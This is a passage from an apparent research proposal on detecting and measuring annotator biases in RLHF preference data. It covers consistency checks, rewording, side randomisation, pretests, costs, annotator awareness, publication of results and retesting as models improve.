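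Using repeated test pairs to decide whose data to keep can exaggerate the measured bias. Suppose one annotator in ten always picks the answer that sounds certain, and the rest ignore tone and choose at random between equally good answers. The certain answer wins 55% of the time. When test pairs are repeated, the first group makes the same choice every time and the others do so half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement near 50% as a likely sign that someone has no real preference, which is true here. But a researcher who dropped the annotators with no preference would keep only those who follow tone, and the certain answer's win rate would rise to 100%. The repeats in the experiment are therefore ordinary comparisons rather than test pairs.

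Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight instead of dropping them, but this has a milder version of the same problem. If half the annotators choose by tone and repeat their picks 95% of the time, while the other half choose by content and repeat theirs 75% of the time, weighting by consistency raises the first group's influence from 50% to 56%. They say that nobody yet knows whether such weighting improves reward models. A researcher could test this by training one reward model with the weights and one without, then comparing how much extra reward each gives to answers that sound certain.

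Rewording can show whether annotators are sensitive to surface features, but only when both versions mean the same thing, which was doubtful for the reactor prompts in PluriHarms. When Ghafouri and colleagues made minimal wording changes in a small additional survey, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores. Rewording well takes skill, so developers should probably save this check for questions about a particular feature. The proposed experiment is a check of this kind for tone.

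Randomising which answer appears on the left takes almost no effort, and every project should do it. If some raters habitually pick the left answer, randomising keeps that habit from systematically favouring one type of answer, though the habit still adds noise. Showing raters some pairs again with the sides reversed reveals who has the habit.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks can catch an annotator who consistently misreads the instructions. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will prefer the reassuring answer every time, whichever answer comes first. The best remedy comes from survey research, where designers test a questionnaire by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer. Beck recommends collecting annotators' reasons in a similar pretest. These reasons should be more trustworthy than those in the choice-blindness experiment, because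 annotators can give them while both answers are still on the screen.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, note that few AI researchers have training in data collection. In a set of slides, the survey methodologist Stephanie Eckman (2025) advises developers to recruit many diverse labellers, pay them adequately, test the task in advance and write instructions at an eighth-grade reading level. Most of this is cheap and sensible, but it won't remove every bias. A preference for certainty that nearly everyone shares would remain even in a diverse workforce, because diversity can only balance out tastes that differ between groups.

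### Cost, awareness and publication

*MIMDE* (2024) reports paying Prolific participants an average of £11.47 an hour. At that rate, the basic test would cost about £3,100 in wages for 54 five-hour sessions. The full test of pay would cost about £49,000, plus up to £12,000 in bonuses. Platform fees and pay for the experts who check the answers would add to both. Professional annotators would cost more. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per comparison, the basic test would cost $5,400 to $54,000 and the full one $86,000 to $860,000. A developer who spends $500,000 on a six-week contract could easily afford the basic test.

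Annotators may also work more carefully if they know that researchers are watching. Beck cites a study in which people cheated less when they sensed that someone might catch them. Researchers can hide what they are looking for. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students knew that their labels would appear in a research paper but not what it was about. Hiding the purpose makes it harder for participants to give the result they think the researcher wants, but they may still try harder than usual.

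A company could avoid much of this problem by running the experiment within an ordinary project, with annotators who have agreed in general terms to take part in research. It could then compare their scores on gold questions in the experiment with those from their usual work. Similar scores would suggest that awareness made little difference. The company would also need to ask whether annotators had discussed the bonus, since crowd workers discuss tasks in online forums. Annotators who hear that others are earning 50% more for the same work may put in less effort, which would make the bonus look more effective than it is.

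Companies have little reason to publish the results, because preference data give them a competitive advantage and a large bias would be embarrassing. According to Lambert's textbook, outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its annotators received, because industrial RLHF is closed. A company could still report the size of each effect without releasing its prompts or answers. Eckman (2024) recommends publishing screenshots of the task, the order of the items, the training materials and the labellers' characteristics, which would let others judge how far the result applies. Registering the experiment publicly in advance would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

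### Repeating the tests as models improve

Some results will go out of date because they depend on the answers that annotators see. Suppose a model makes an error in 20% of its answers and annotators notice half of those errors. A later model makes errors in 5% of its answers, but annotators notice only a tenth of them. The share of answers with an unnoticed error falls from 10% to 4.5%, but annotators now miss 90% of errors instead of half, so they are less likely to mark down a confident answer for being wrong. The test of confidence therefore needs repeating with each major generation of models, especially for pairs that contain errors.

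Test results for agreement, length and repetition also depend on the model. A new model may flatter more subtly, write answers of more similar length or repeat different myths. Egocentric discounting could change because annotators come to expect better answers. The effects of response form and pay depend more on the task and the people, so a developer can probably wait to retest them until the task or the people change. A single result isn't enough to rely on. EGAP notes that when researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval.

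Each repeat of the confidence test should include some of the old pairs alongside new ones. If the preference for certainty changes on both, the annotators or their working conditions have probably changed. If it changes only on the new pairs, the model's answers are a more likely cause.
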